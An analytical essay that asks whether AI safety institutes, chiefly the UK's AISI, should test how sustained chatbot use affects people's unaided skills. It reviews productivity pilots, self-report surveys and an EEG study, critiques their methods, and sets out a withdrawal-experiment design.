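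One strand of the programme comes closer, because AISI describes it as studying "the impact of automation on operator skills". This is probably a project on workforce development for machines under software control, led by King's College London with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics. The announcement gives only the project's title and aim, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested operators with the automation switched off. If they did, the project would be the nearest thing to an institute-backed measurement of unaided skill. AISI expected the grants to produce findings within 12 months, so results may exist, but they would concern people who run specialised machinery and might have little bearing on someone who uses a chatbot to write.

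### The workplace productivity pilot

AISI has also measured how well people perform ordinary tasks with and without AI. AISI's *AI and the future of work*, published in February 2026, describes a pilot in which researchers recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned them to work either with a language model released in early 2025 or without AI. The researchers designed the tasks to require no specialist knowledge and to cover four kinds of work common across many occupations: monitoring a process, specifying technical equipment, planning and prioritising, and interpreting information for other people.

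A second AI model graded the answers against a marking scheme, and people checked a sample of the grades. On average, participants with AI scored 25% higher for quality and earned 61% more points per minute. There was no clear overall difference in the time taken per answer.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. When participants interpreted information for somebody else, those with AI took 42% less time but produced work of the same quality. On monitoring and equipment tasks, AI improved quality by a little over a fifth without saving time. It made no measurable difference to planning. AISI describes the results as preliminary. The groups were small, with only about 60 people on each side of each comparison if each person did one task.

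AISI's account of the pilot mentions no later test in which the AI group worked without AI. As in the misuse trials, someone who used the model to understand the material could score the same as someone who copied its answer. Giving everyone a similar task without AI at the end would have helped distinguish the two.

One extra task would not have detected deskilling, because nobody loses a skill in a single session. Deskilling would also have been hard to detect because the tasks avoided specialist knowledge, which is much of what an accountant or an engineer stands to lose. The researchers made that choice so that their results would apply to many jobs. AISI plans to add more kinds of work and to test how well AI agents do the tasks with minimal human input. The agent tests would produce information about what AI can do, but very little about the people who use it.

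### Which outcomes have a published measurement

The table lists these studies alongside the outcomes that matter most for evaluating the effects of sustained use. Nearly all the entries come from AISI, which has published the relevant experiments.

| Outcome | Published institute measurement | Longest period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Yes: political attitudes after talking to AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months after the conversation |
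| Political knowledge | Yes: beliefs after research with a chatbot or search engine (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues) | One research task |
| Attachment | Yes: sadness at parting, wish for future companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 weeks of weekday use |
| Wellbeing | Yes: depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 weeks of weekday use |
| Productivity | Yes, but only while people had AI (AISI) | One session |
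| Judgement | In part: whether people noticed false claims (Hackenburg and colleagues); no measurement of change over time found | One conversation |
| Unaided skill | None found | None |
| Persistence | None found | None |

The lower rows are emptier than the upper ones, and the time such studies take doesn't fully explain the difference. Long studies are expensive and difficult, but AISI has run them to measure other things. Its researchers have followed people's opinions for up to ten months and their feelings for four weeks, and 89% of participants in the four-week trial stayed until the end.

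I found no AISI work on this subject, but some may exist because AISI does not publish everything it does. Its researchers have certainly thought about the subject, since two of them helped write the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues on measuring overreliance.

None of the titles that AISI lists in *Updates on AISI's work*, up to 26 October 2026, refers to unaided skill, learning or thinking. The Human Influence team's two latest posts cover how the wording of a question affects sycophancy and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Both test how models behave, so they could help explain why a chatbot harms someone's judgement, but they can't show that such harm has occurred.

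The other institutes seem less likely to have filled the gap. The American center focuses on security risks, and the international network's detailed guidance covers only tests without human users. But a small study from an institute in Japan or South Korea would be easy to miss if it were published only in the local language. The gap is therefore much better established for AISI than for institutes in general.

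### Autonomy in the International AI Safety Report

Governments have paid some attention to the possibility that AI weakens thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises existing research for policymakers, has a chapter on it. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the report, and AISI staff served in its secretariat.

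The chapter, "Risks to human autonomy", is next to one on jobs in the report's section on systemic risks. It is about seven pages long, the same as the chapter on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues could draw on years of dedicated testing by institutes and companies for the cyberattacks chapter, but they had to rely on a small number of academic studies for the effects of AI on unaided thinking.

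Accordingly, they conclude that AI use *may* affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They also describe early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. They make no policy recommendations on this or any other risk.

Bengio and colleagues limit the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This scope suits cyberattacks, where the newest models are usually the most dangerous. It suits the weakening of users' thinking less well, because a two-year-old chatbot can do a teenager's algebra homework. The people most affected may be using free, older or cheaper models that institutes no longer have much reason to test.

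The report also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. This is a real difficulty for critical thinking, where the evidence is thin. It includes an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies and a survey of 666 people about their use of AI. Neither study randomly assigned people to use AI, so something else could explain the results.

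## Why long-run effects on thinking go untested, and whether institutes should test them

AI developers and the researchers who publish at the main AI conferences also pay little attention to weakened thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) tried to measure and explain this neglect in *Brainrot*. Their explanations concern companies and universities, and only some apply to a government institute.

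### Counting the missing research

Chalkidis and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen searched the technical reports and safety documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published about their models between 2022 and 2025. They looked for words linked to particular risks, then read each passage to check that the word had the relevant meaning. Discussing a risk was enough for it to count. Hate speech and discrimination appeared from the beginning, and cyberattacks and weapons became more prominent over the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received far less attention.

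The two researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. Of about 18,000 papers published in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. More than 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety in some form. They found no papers on deskilling in 2025 or the three years before.

The exact count of 10 is unreliable. For deskilling, the published list of search terms has only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". None of these appears in the title of Macnamara and colleagues' paper on "skill decay" or Liu and colleagues' paper on "persistence" and "independent performance". The list includes "over-reliance" but not "overreliance", the spelling Ibrahim and colleagues use. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many conference papers to check the results by hand, so they narrowed their search terms. They give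 examples of the narrower terms for child abuse but not for deskilling, which makes the count hard to reproduce.

The choice of conferences probably matters more than the choice of words. Most people who publish at NeurIPS or ICML build or analyse models, while researchers who test people tend to publish elsewhere. The evidence on deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite includes a survey of office workers published at a human-computer interaction conference, a study of doctors in a medical journal and a study of students in an education journal. A search of those venues would have produced a very different count. Chalkidis and Søgaard did look at FAccT, a conference that welcomes work on AI's effects on people, and found more papers on false or unreliable information than on the other risks.

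Even if the search missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true figure would be 100 out of 18,000, still under 1%. It seems safe to conclude that people who build AI models rarely study how the models affect users' skills, and that psychologists, doctors and education researchers have done most of this research. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not examine safety institutes.

### Which explanations fit an institute

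Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies concentrate on risks that the law covers, and on risks that affect whether customers trust a product or feel comfortable with it. Some harms are easier to see than others. Researchers choose problems on which they can make quick progress. Industry has the money, computers and jobs, so academics end up studying what industry studies. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception, and they did not test it.

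Legal duties and sales explain companies' behaviour better than institutes' behaviour. AISI has no product to sell and isn't trying to avoid a fine. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception because it enforces a law, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found no AI legislation outside China that directly addresses deskilling or addiction.

Commercial pressure could still reach AISI indirectly, since it depends on companies for access to their models. A company may be less receptive to evidence that the instant answers its customers like leave them less able to work without AI than to a report of a jailbreak, which it can fix and take credit for fixing. This is speculation, and there is no public sign that concern about companies' reactions has influenced AISI.

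Institutes find the harm as hard to see as anyone else does. A tester can see what is wrong with a chatbot's instructions for making a poison by reading them, but a correct solution to an equation looks the same whether the student learns from it or copies it out.

Slow harms, such as a student failing to learn algebra, also rarely produce an incident that somebody can report. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to pick out cases of overreliance from 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number had risen as AI spread. Such a database can capture examples like the lawyers who cited invented cases, because there was a court, a date and a document.

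A preference for easy problems would help to explain why institutes run many automated tests, but not why AISI runs months-long follow-ups of people's opinions.

Industry may influence institutes through the people the institutes hire. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits technical experts from leading companies and universities, and its home page advertises a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Someone who has spent years worrying about dangerous capabilities will probably keep worrying about them in a government job. This looks more like a shared habit of thought than pressure from companies, since AISI has reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested, and Google DeepMind has run its own experiment on overreliance.

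### How institutes choose risks, and when they test

AISI's stated criteria for choosing risks may explain the lack of testing better than any of these five reasons. AISI considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed research body is the best organisation to work on solutions.

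Weakened thinking could be widespread, but its severity is much less clear. A teenager who can't solve equations has lost something valuable, but is harmed far less than the victim of a biological attack. The link to national security is also weak for most users. It is stronger for people who run power grids or telecoms networks, who are the main focus of AISI's published plans on overreliance.

Weakened thinking also fits poorly with the criterion that advanced AI should make a risk worse, since an old chatbot can do a student's homework. This could change, because earlier models drafted paragraphs, but newer ones can take over a whole project, including the planning and checking that a worker used to do herself. If people lose the skills they stop practising, more capable models put more skills at risk.

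The American center's mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" is a further obstacle, because only a long study can demonstrate a slow effect, and an institute with this mandate has little reason to begin one. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the evidence is thin partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance, and that governments shouldn't wait for serious cases of long-term harm before acting. That is fair, but people could say the same about almost any harm they can imagine. The argument better supports a modest study to find out whether there is a problem than a large programme that assumes there is one.

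Evaluators usually have days or weeks with a model before its release, which rules out some kinds of test. Suppose a developer lends AISI a new model three weeks before launch. AISI can ask it thousands of questions about chemistry in that time, but it can't find out what six months of use would do to a trainee accountant. By the time it could, the developer might well have replaced the model.

The effects that worry researchers most would take even longer to appear. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that researchers who detected an effect after ten minutes of AI use warn that it could compound over months and years and become hard to reverse. This warning is an extrapolation, and checking it would take just as long.

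Timing therefore explains why pre-release evaluations include no such test, but not why AISI has published none at all, since AISI also tests models after launch and runs research that isn't tied to any release.

### Arguments for testing by institutes

The simplest argument for testing is the number of people exposed. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a report that economists produced with OpenAI, showing that about 70% of ChatGPT traffic in 2025 was unrelated to work, so studies of employees would miss most of the use. Exposure is not proof of harm, since billions of people use maps and calculators without much damage, but only measurement can show whether chatbots are as harmless.

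Access to companies is a second, less certain advantage. CFG, a European think tank, argues in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* that only social media companies hold the detailed, long-run records of individuals that could settle whether their products do harm. It accuses the companies of citing inconclusive public research in court while withholding those records. An institute that already works with AI developers could try to obtain similar records before the same thing happens with chatbots.

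However, lending a model to evaluators is a much smaller step than handing over customers' conversations. We found no published agreement under which companies give AISI such records to study users' skills, though its research agenda does include analysing usage data with developers and police to understand criminal requests. Even complete records would have limits, because a student's chat history can show that he asked for essays but not whether he could have written them himself.

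AISI also knows how to run large trials, but it would still need some outside expertise. To find out whether a sixteen-year-old has learned algebra, researchers need two maths tests of equal difficulty and a school willing to give them. Education researchers have been solving such problems for decades, so AISI would do better to work with them than to start from nothing.

The argument closest to an institute's existing work concerns the people who have to check AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A manager who approves everything an AI proposes doesn't really control it. Someone has to notice when the code has a security hole or the diagnosis doesn't fit the patient.

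Ibrahim and colleagues expect checking AI output to become harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes will look more convincing. They also expect legal and social reasons for human oversight to persist. If using AI weakens the skills people need to check its output, it also makes human oversight less effective as a safeguard.

A sceptic could answer that most people who forget their algebra will never oversee anything dangerous, so a country needs only a limited number of good checkers. It could train and retest them, as airlines do with pilots, and use other AI systems to help them.

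This answer is good but incomplete. AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), so leaving the checking to machines would be risky. The people who will do the checking in 2035 are students and junior staff today, and a programmer who never learns to find a bug can't later become the expert who reviews an AI's code. An institute therefore has a much stronger reason to study trainees in fields such as software and medicine than to study whether the public's spelling is getting worse.

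### Arguments against

The main drawback of testing would be a loss of focus. According to The Straits Times, Burnham also pointed to signs that AI had helped whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. A minister could reasonably ask why a security institute was setting maths tests when such attacks were under way and there were doubts about whether safety methods would keep working.

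The staff who run experiments on persuasion mostly do not test whether a model can hack a network. The immediate choice may be between another study of opinions and a first study of unaided skill, and choosing the second would not take cyber specialists off their work. But studies of people still compete with security tests for money and managers' attention. If ministers believed that a loss of control was close, they might cut the persuasion studies as well. The objection is therefore strong against an expensive new programme but weak against adding a test to a trial that AISI would run anyway.

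It would also be hard to attribute a decline to a particular model. A student might use ChatGPT for essays, Gemini for searches and a third product for maths, and all three could change during the school year. CFG argues that this kind of harm builds up over many interactions and that no single design feature causes it.

How a company sets up its product may matter more than the model inside it. Early Adapters' *We're Testing AI for the Wrong Failure*, an opinion piece whose author is promoting a book on adaptability, calls for safety tests to cover users' abilities, but the author concedes that the problem lies in deployment, not the model. The main example is the mathematics experiment in which students did worse after using a tutor that gave answers, but not after using one that gave hints.

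Researchers can learn a lot about long-run effects on thinking without attributing them to one model. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer without identifying the brand responsible in each patient. Similarly, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that answers at once or one that asks them to try first, to see which does more damage.

Weak attribution would still limit how AISI could use the result. AISI lists three ways its research has an impact: informing governments, shaping international standards and working with individual developers. Evidence about a type of product would work well for the first two, but would give AISI less to say to any one developer.

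Some people will object to a government measuring how well its citizens think. It isn't obvious that officials should decide whether writing one's own emails is a skill worth keeping. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing mental arithmetic to calculators is less worrying, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They argue that language models are different because these models still make mistakes and affect reasoning, writing and judgement together. Their point about mistakes will weaken as models improve.

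Judgement is especially difficult for a government to assess. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that career and relationship advice has no clear standard of correctness, which makes it hard to say when somebody relies on AI too much. If officials announced that chatbots were making voters less critical, many voters would suspect a political motive. Some researchers also want to go beyond measurement, including Chalkidis and Søgaard, who favour enforced limits on use for some people.

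An institute could avoid much of this trouble by testing volunteers on skills that have right answers, then publishing the results for people to use as they like. A driver who learns that satellite navigation is weakening her sense of direction may decide to keep using it. Chatbot users can't make a similarly informed choice if they don't notice what they are losing. AISI has already measured how chatbots change political opinions, which is a more sensitive subject than people's ability to do fractions. This argument is weaker for children, because adults have to decide which skills children should learn. A ministry responsible for schools has a better claim to make that decision than a security institute.

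England's Department for Education published *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, in January 2025 and added a section on cognitive development a year later. Under that section, suppliers should make every effort to reduce the risk of "cognitive deskilling". By default, a product should offer hints first and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It should also detect signs of offloading, such as a pupil pasting in text or clicking a button to reveal the answer, and report them to teachers.

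The same reasoning would make health regulators responsible for doctors who lose diagnostic skills, and consumer bodies for companies that exaggerate what an AI tutor can do. These organisations know their fields better than AISI does, but they would leave gaps. The education standards cover products for schools and colleges in England, so they probably don't apply when a pupil does his homework with an ordinary chatbot on his phone. No public body is obviously responsible for an adult who uses the same chatbot for emails and tax forms.

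The Department for Education also relies heavily on suppliers, who have an interest in good results. *Generative AI* says they should publish a plan that includes "outcome measures", but the department doesn't specify which measures would reveal harm to a child's thinking. Counting pasted answers shows how pupils use a product but doesn't measure what they can do without it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulation can't work without precise measures of overreliance. Without taking over the department's job, an institute could develop tests of unaided skill that the department could ask every supplier to use.

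## Choosing what to measure

An institute must decide which skill to test before it can write a test of unaided skill. "Capacity for independent thought" is too vague to test. After a year with a chatbot, a student might solve equations as well as ever but give up sooner on the hard ones. Another might write a good essay alone but overlook a false claim in one that AI wrote. In a single overall score, a gain in one ability could hide a loss in another.

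### Six outcomes and how to test them

The most direct outcome to measure is unaided task skill, which researchers can test by setting a task under supervision. Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used short reasoning problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant must work out the ball's price. Many people's first thought is 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Such problems are quick to mark but narrow, since somebody who solves them all may still have forgotten how to structure a report. Some people will also have seen this famous problem before. Researchers also have to make sure that the work is unaided. Even with an interviewer asking the questions, only 20 of the 22 participants reported using no AI.

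Measuring persistence requires problems that are hard but solvable, such as a number puzzle with a "skip" button. Researchers can count skips, as Liu and colleagues did, or time how long people try before skipping. However, a skip doesn't always mean giving up, since a participant who earns the same fee either way may sensibly move on to an easier puzzle. Bari and colleagues instead asked people whether they agreed that "AI has reduced my patience to struggle with problems", which is a worse measure because people may not have noticed the change.

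Researchers can test whether people detect errors in AI output by planting some. A participant might compare a news article with an AI summary of it and mark anything the summary gets wrong, such as a profit reported as a loss. Some of the summaries have to be correct, because otherwise a participant could catch every error by rejecting all of them. The main weakness of this method is that people look harder when they know they are being tested, so a worker who finds four errors out of five in a laboratory might find only one during ordinary work.

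Researchers can easily measure how accurately people judge their own ability. After ten algebra problems, the researcher asks, "How many did you get right?" A student who guesses eight but got five has overestimated by three. But people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, so a change in difficulty can look like a change in self-knowledge. An accurate guess also doesn't imply skill, since a student who got only two right can correctly guess two.

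To test whether people remember their own work, researchers need to interview them after they hand it in, with questions such as "What was your main argument, and what evidence did you give for it?" The score shows how much the person took in from one piece of work, which matters mainly if the work was supposed to teach them something. Someone with an excellent memory may still score low if a chatbot wrote their essay.

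Independence of views concerns how far a person's conclusions follow the AI's. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, suggest measuring how much people's conclusions differ from AI suggestions under matched conditions. For example, participants could write 150 words on whether their town should ban cars from its centre, and researchers could compare the answers with a chatbot's. Researchers can measure variety, which is a property of a group, by comparing the participants' answers with one another. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores similarity scores as a way to detect AI's influence on writing.

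Similar answers don't prove that people failed to think. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls variety of output a flawed proxy for critical thinking, because someone may consider an AI's text carefully and decide to leave it as it is.

Variety matters most when people check one another's work. Suppose each of five engineers has a 20% chance of missing a fault in a bridge design. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on the same chatbot, which also has a 20% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 5. Each engineer is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the added risk.

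### Surveys that ask people how they think

Surveys cost much less than these tests. Three of them report that people who use AI more, or trust it more, think less critically, but none included a problem for participants to solve. The three surveys therefore lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what their designers say they measure.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. The questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people analyse arguments and apply their reasoning to realistic situations. But respondents rated themselves on all eight of Gerlich's critical thinking questions, such as how often they compare sources or how confident they are at spotting fake news. People who overrate their own judgement will therefore score well. Four of the eight questions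 are about how people treat information from AI tools. People who distrust AI, and so rarely use it, will probably score highly on those four. This would produce a link between low use and "critical thinking" even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

The survey also wasn't specifically about chatbots. Its main question on AI use gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, and its questions on cognitive offloading covered Google searches and smartphone reminders.

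Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more rated their critical thinking lower, but the strength of the link is unclear. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and another gives it as −0.68. The −0.49 figure may refer only to a question about evaluating sources, for which the text reports −0.494. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other can account for, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68.

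In September 2025 the journal published a correction (Gerlich (2025), *Correction*) to replace a table that had duplicated another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected. The corrected paper still contains both correlations. Gerlich describes one of its tables as relating AI use to critical thinking, but that table has rows for education, gender, occupation and age, and none for AI use.

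Lee and colleagues, most at Microsoft and one at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had used it for and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated whether six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating work, had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI. The share of tasks rated as taking less effort ranged from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension. When participants had more confidence in the AI, they were less likely to report thinking critically. The odds that they did were about half as high for each extra point on a five-point confidence scale.

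Lee and colleagues suggest that less effort could mean AI made the same thinking easier or did it for people, or that people thought less. It could also reflect confusion between critical thinking and work in general, which the researchers found in some participants. Effort is also a poor guide to ability, since an experienced driver parks with less effort than a learner. Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation, and they recommend that future studies use tasks or ask people to think aloud.

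The news site 404 Media covered the survey under the headline *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"*. The quoted words come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who leave routine cases to a machine get too little practice to handle the exceptions. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this had happened to their participants.

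*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students spent seven to ten minutes rating statements about their trust in AI, how much they used it for coursework, and three habits: reflection, a need to understand things, and critical thinking. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which trust increases use and use weakens the habits.

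Each link in the model is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread. A student one standard deviation above average in AI use had a predicted score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection, 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on need for understanding. These differences are sizeable, but Choudhuri and colleagues assumed the direction of influence when they built the model. It can estimate each link's strength, but answers collected at a single time can't show whether AI use changed the habits or the habits changed AI use. The researchers accept that they report associations, not causes.

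The agreement between the three surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they use different definitions of critical thinking. Gerlich's questions are mainly about checking information. Lee and colleagues used six activities from a classification of educational goals. Choudhuri and colleagues asked about openness to other views and scepticism towards claims. All three surveys rely on self-report, so a bias in how AI users describe themselves could affect all of them.

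### How a survey could find harm where there is none

Suppose a university has 200 students and AI has no effect on how any of them think. The half who enjoy effortful thinking score 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire about it, and the half who dislike it score 2. Each student would have had the same score before chatbots existed. The students who dislike effort have more reason to use a chatbot, so 70 of them become heavy users, compared with 30 of those who enjoy it.

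| | Enjoy effortful thinking (score 4) | Dislike it (score 2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 30 | 70 | 2.6 |
| Light AI users | 70 | 30 | 3.4 |

Heavy users score 0.8 points lower on average, and the correlation between heavy use and the score is −0.40, about as strong as the link that Choudhuri and colleagues found for critical thinking. A researcher who saw only the survey might conclude that AI use had lowered heavy users' scores by 0.8 points, when it had no effect on them. Statisticians call this reverse causation, because the lower scores led to the heavy use.

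Choudhuri and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They describe the need for understanding as "a stable difference in what feels intellectually satisfying", but they model it as something that AI use lowers. A stable trait is more likely to influence how much students use AI than to be changed by it. They also found that the links in their model did not differ significantly between students with more and less experience of AI. If AI gradually weakened these habits, the links should arguably be stronger among the more experienced students, though a comparison of two groups of about 150 could miss a moderate difference.

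Something else could also cause both heavy use and low scores. A student with an evening job, for example, has less time to reflect on coursework and more reason to hand it to a chatbot. If AI also does harm, the survey results would make that harm look larger than it is. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign AI use, or at least test students before they become heavy users.

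### What brain recordings can show

Brain recordings seem to avoid the problems of self-report. The best-known example is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a four-month MIT study (Kosmyna et al., 2025) that used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp while 54 people wrote essays. For three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 of the 54 took part in a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and people from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

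Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different electrodes are related. That group also felt the least ownership of their essays and did worst at quoting from them. The differences partly persisted when these participants later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". Other researchers now use the phrase for several things. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), it can mean a decline in one person's engagement and skills, or a software team's fading understanding of its own system. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, lists the EEG study under reasoning and critical thinking, although connectivity, ownership and recall are not tests of reasoning.

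Connectivity during a task shows, at most, what the brain is doing at the time. Electrodes on the leg muscles would record less activity in a man riding an escalator than in a woman climbing stairs, but they wouldn't show that his legs were weaker. To find out, a researcher would have to test both of them on the stairs, ideally before and after he spent several months taking escalators.

The fourth session came closer to this because it took ChatGPT away from people who had been using it. But if the 18 participants split evenly, only nine were in that position. The no-tools group had also written three essays unaided by then, so if they did better than the former ChatGPT users, the reason could be practice rather than any harm from ChatGPT.

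Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that participants in the fourth session wrote on topics they had seen before. No group kept its original tool on a familiar topic, so the effect of switching is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. They estimate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

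They also question the brain measurements. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose those analyses or allowed for chance findings. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more significant connections than the no-tools group. Lower connectivity could also reflect a different strategy, shifts in attention or low motivation.

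The quoting test is closer to a measure of what people retained, but Stanković and colleagues found that the study reports its fourth-session results inconsistently. In the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion they quoted less accurately. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence shows learning, and say that participants' explanations of their arguments would have been better evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues asked for such explanations but did not report the results.

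One of the criticisms is weak. Stanković and colleagues note that the search-engine group did not do significantly worse than the no-tools group in the quoting test, and they take this as evidence against the idea that people build up more debt as they delegate more. But a comparison of two groups of 18 can easily miss a real difference, and people delegate much less of the writing when they search for a fact than when they ask AI for a paragraph.

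The two sides agree on some next steps, since Kosmyna and colleagues themselves proposed running a longer study and dividing the writing task into parts. In such a study, an EEG recording could help indicate how hard people were working, but it couldn't replace a test of how well they write.

### The calculator objection

Even a well-measured loss may not matter. Many adults are slow at long division, but few mind, because their phones have calculators. If AI becomes just as available, testing people without it may be no more useful than testing accountants without spreadsheets. People have also worried about earlier tools, and Lee and colleagues note that Socrates objected to writing.

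The philosophical view known as the extended mind takes this further by treating some tools as part of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for it in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people search their memory. They argued that the notebook does the job of memory so well that its contents count among Otto's beliefs. On this view, a withdrawal test resembles taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he has forgotten where the museum is.

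However, a chatbot is not much like the notebook. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he always has it with him, trusts it automatically and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. When a chatbot answers a new question, most people have never considered or accepted that answer before, and they would be unwise to trust it automatically.

Gutoreva and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of the extended mind and argue that AI should count as part of the self. But like Ibrahim and colleagues, they distinguish AI from a calculator, because AI also weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. They worry that people will hand over judgement without deciding which parts of it to keep. They don't object to the loss of skills in itself, since people have always reorganised their thinking around new tools.

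AI can also be unavailable, though this is often only a nuisance. Someone who can't write a wedding speech without a chatbot can usually wait for an outage to end, but a nurse may have to work out a child's dose before the network is restored. Outages will matter less as more capable models run on phones and hospital computers without an internet connection.

The reply that AI can be wrong is stronger, because people often need some of the lost skill to notice its mistakes. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to multiply 38 by 52 but types 3.8 by mistake, and the calculator shows 197.6. She can catch the error without doing long multiplication if she can estimate that the answer should be about 40 times 50, or 2,000. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 58 of the 319 workers described obstacles to checking AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

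Lee and colleagues warn that judgement can fade without practice on ordinary tasks, so people who check AI output only when the stakes are high may be less able to do it well.

People need some skills to learn others. To solve x/3 + x/4 = 7, a student has to add the fractions, which gives 7x/12 = 7 and so x = 12. A student who never learned to add fractions can get the answer from a chatbot, but he won't understand the first step, and he will have the same difficulty in almost every later topic. This is a good reason to teach children fractions before they rely on AI, though not for a fifty-year-old to keep practising them.

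### Which losses count

These replies suggest that the loss of a skill counts if the person is likely to need the skill when AI is unavailable and the task can't wait, to catch an AI error that nobody else would catch, or to learn something else they will need. It also counts if they would want to keep the skill even if AI were perfect and always available, as someone who enjoys writing letters to her children might. Researchers can find out whether people would want to keep a skill only by asking them, preferably before it has faded.

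By this rule, most adults can lose long division without harm, but a thirteen-year-old who hasn't learned fractions has a problem. A radiologist who can no longer spot a tumour that the software missed has lost a skill that matters to her patients, even if she never works without the software. The five engineers have also lost something that matters, because none of them can be relied on to catch the chatbot's errors.

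Researchers should choose a test based on why losing the skill would matter. If a nurse has to work without AI during a network failure, researchers should test her unaided skill and persistence. If a student needs fractions for algebra, the test should measure how well he goes on to learn algebra. A programmer may never again have to write a whole program by hand, so his score on that task may not matter much. If his job is to approve code that AI has written, it would be better to plant security holes in some of it and see which he finds.

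## Short experiments that give people AI and then remove it

A test of unaided skill can show that a heavy AI user does badly alone, but not that AI is the reason. To find out, researchers can have one group practise with AI and another without it, then take the AI away and compare the groups. Several teams have done this with school mathematics, programming and other tasks. In most of the best-known experiments, people who had practised with AI did worse once it was removed than people who had practised without it. Other experiments found no difference, and some found a gain.

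### The withdrawal design, step by step

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 trainee bookkeepers are learning to find mistakes in accounts. They first take a pretest without AI, which gives each trainee a starting score. The pretest also lets the researchers drop anyone who can't do the task at all, or isn't paying attention, before AI can affect the result.

A computer then randomly assigns half of the trainees to use AI. This rules out reverse causation, because both groups get roughly equal numbers of people who dislike effort. Small groups can still differ by chance, which the pretest scores help correct.

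Both groups practise on the same accounts for the same length of time. The researchers have to make sure that the control group works without AI, which has proved difficult. They also have to decide what to give the control group instead, since a chatbot may help people more than no aid at all but no more than a good textbook.

Next, the researchers remove the AI, ideally while also taking something away from the control group. Otherwise, trainees who had the AI might do badly just because their screen has changed. Everyone then takes the same supervised test without help, which separates each trainee's own skill from the AI's.

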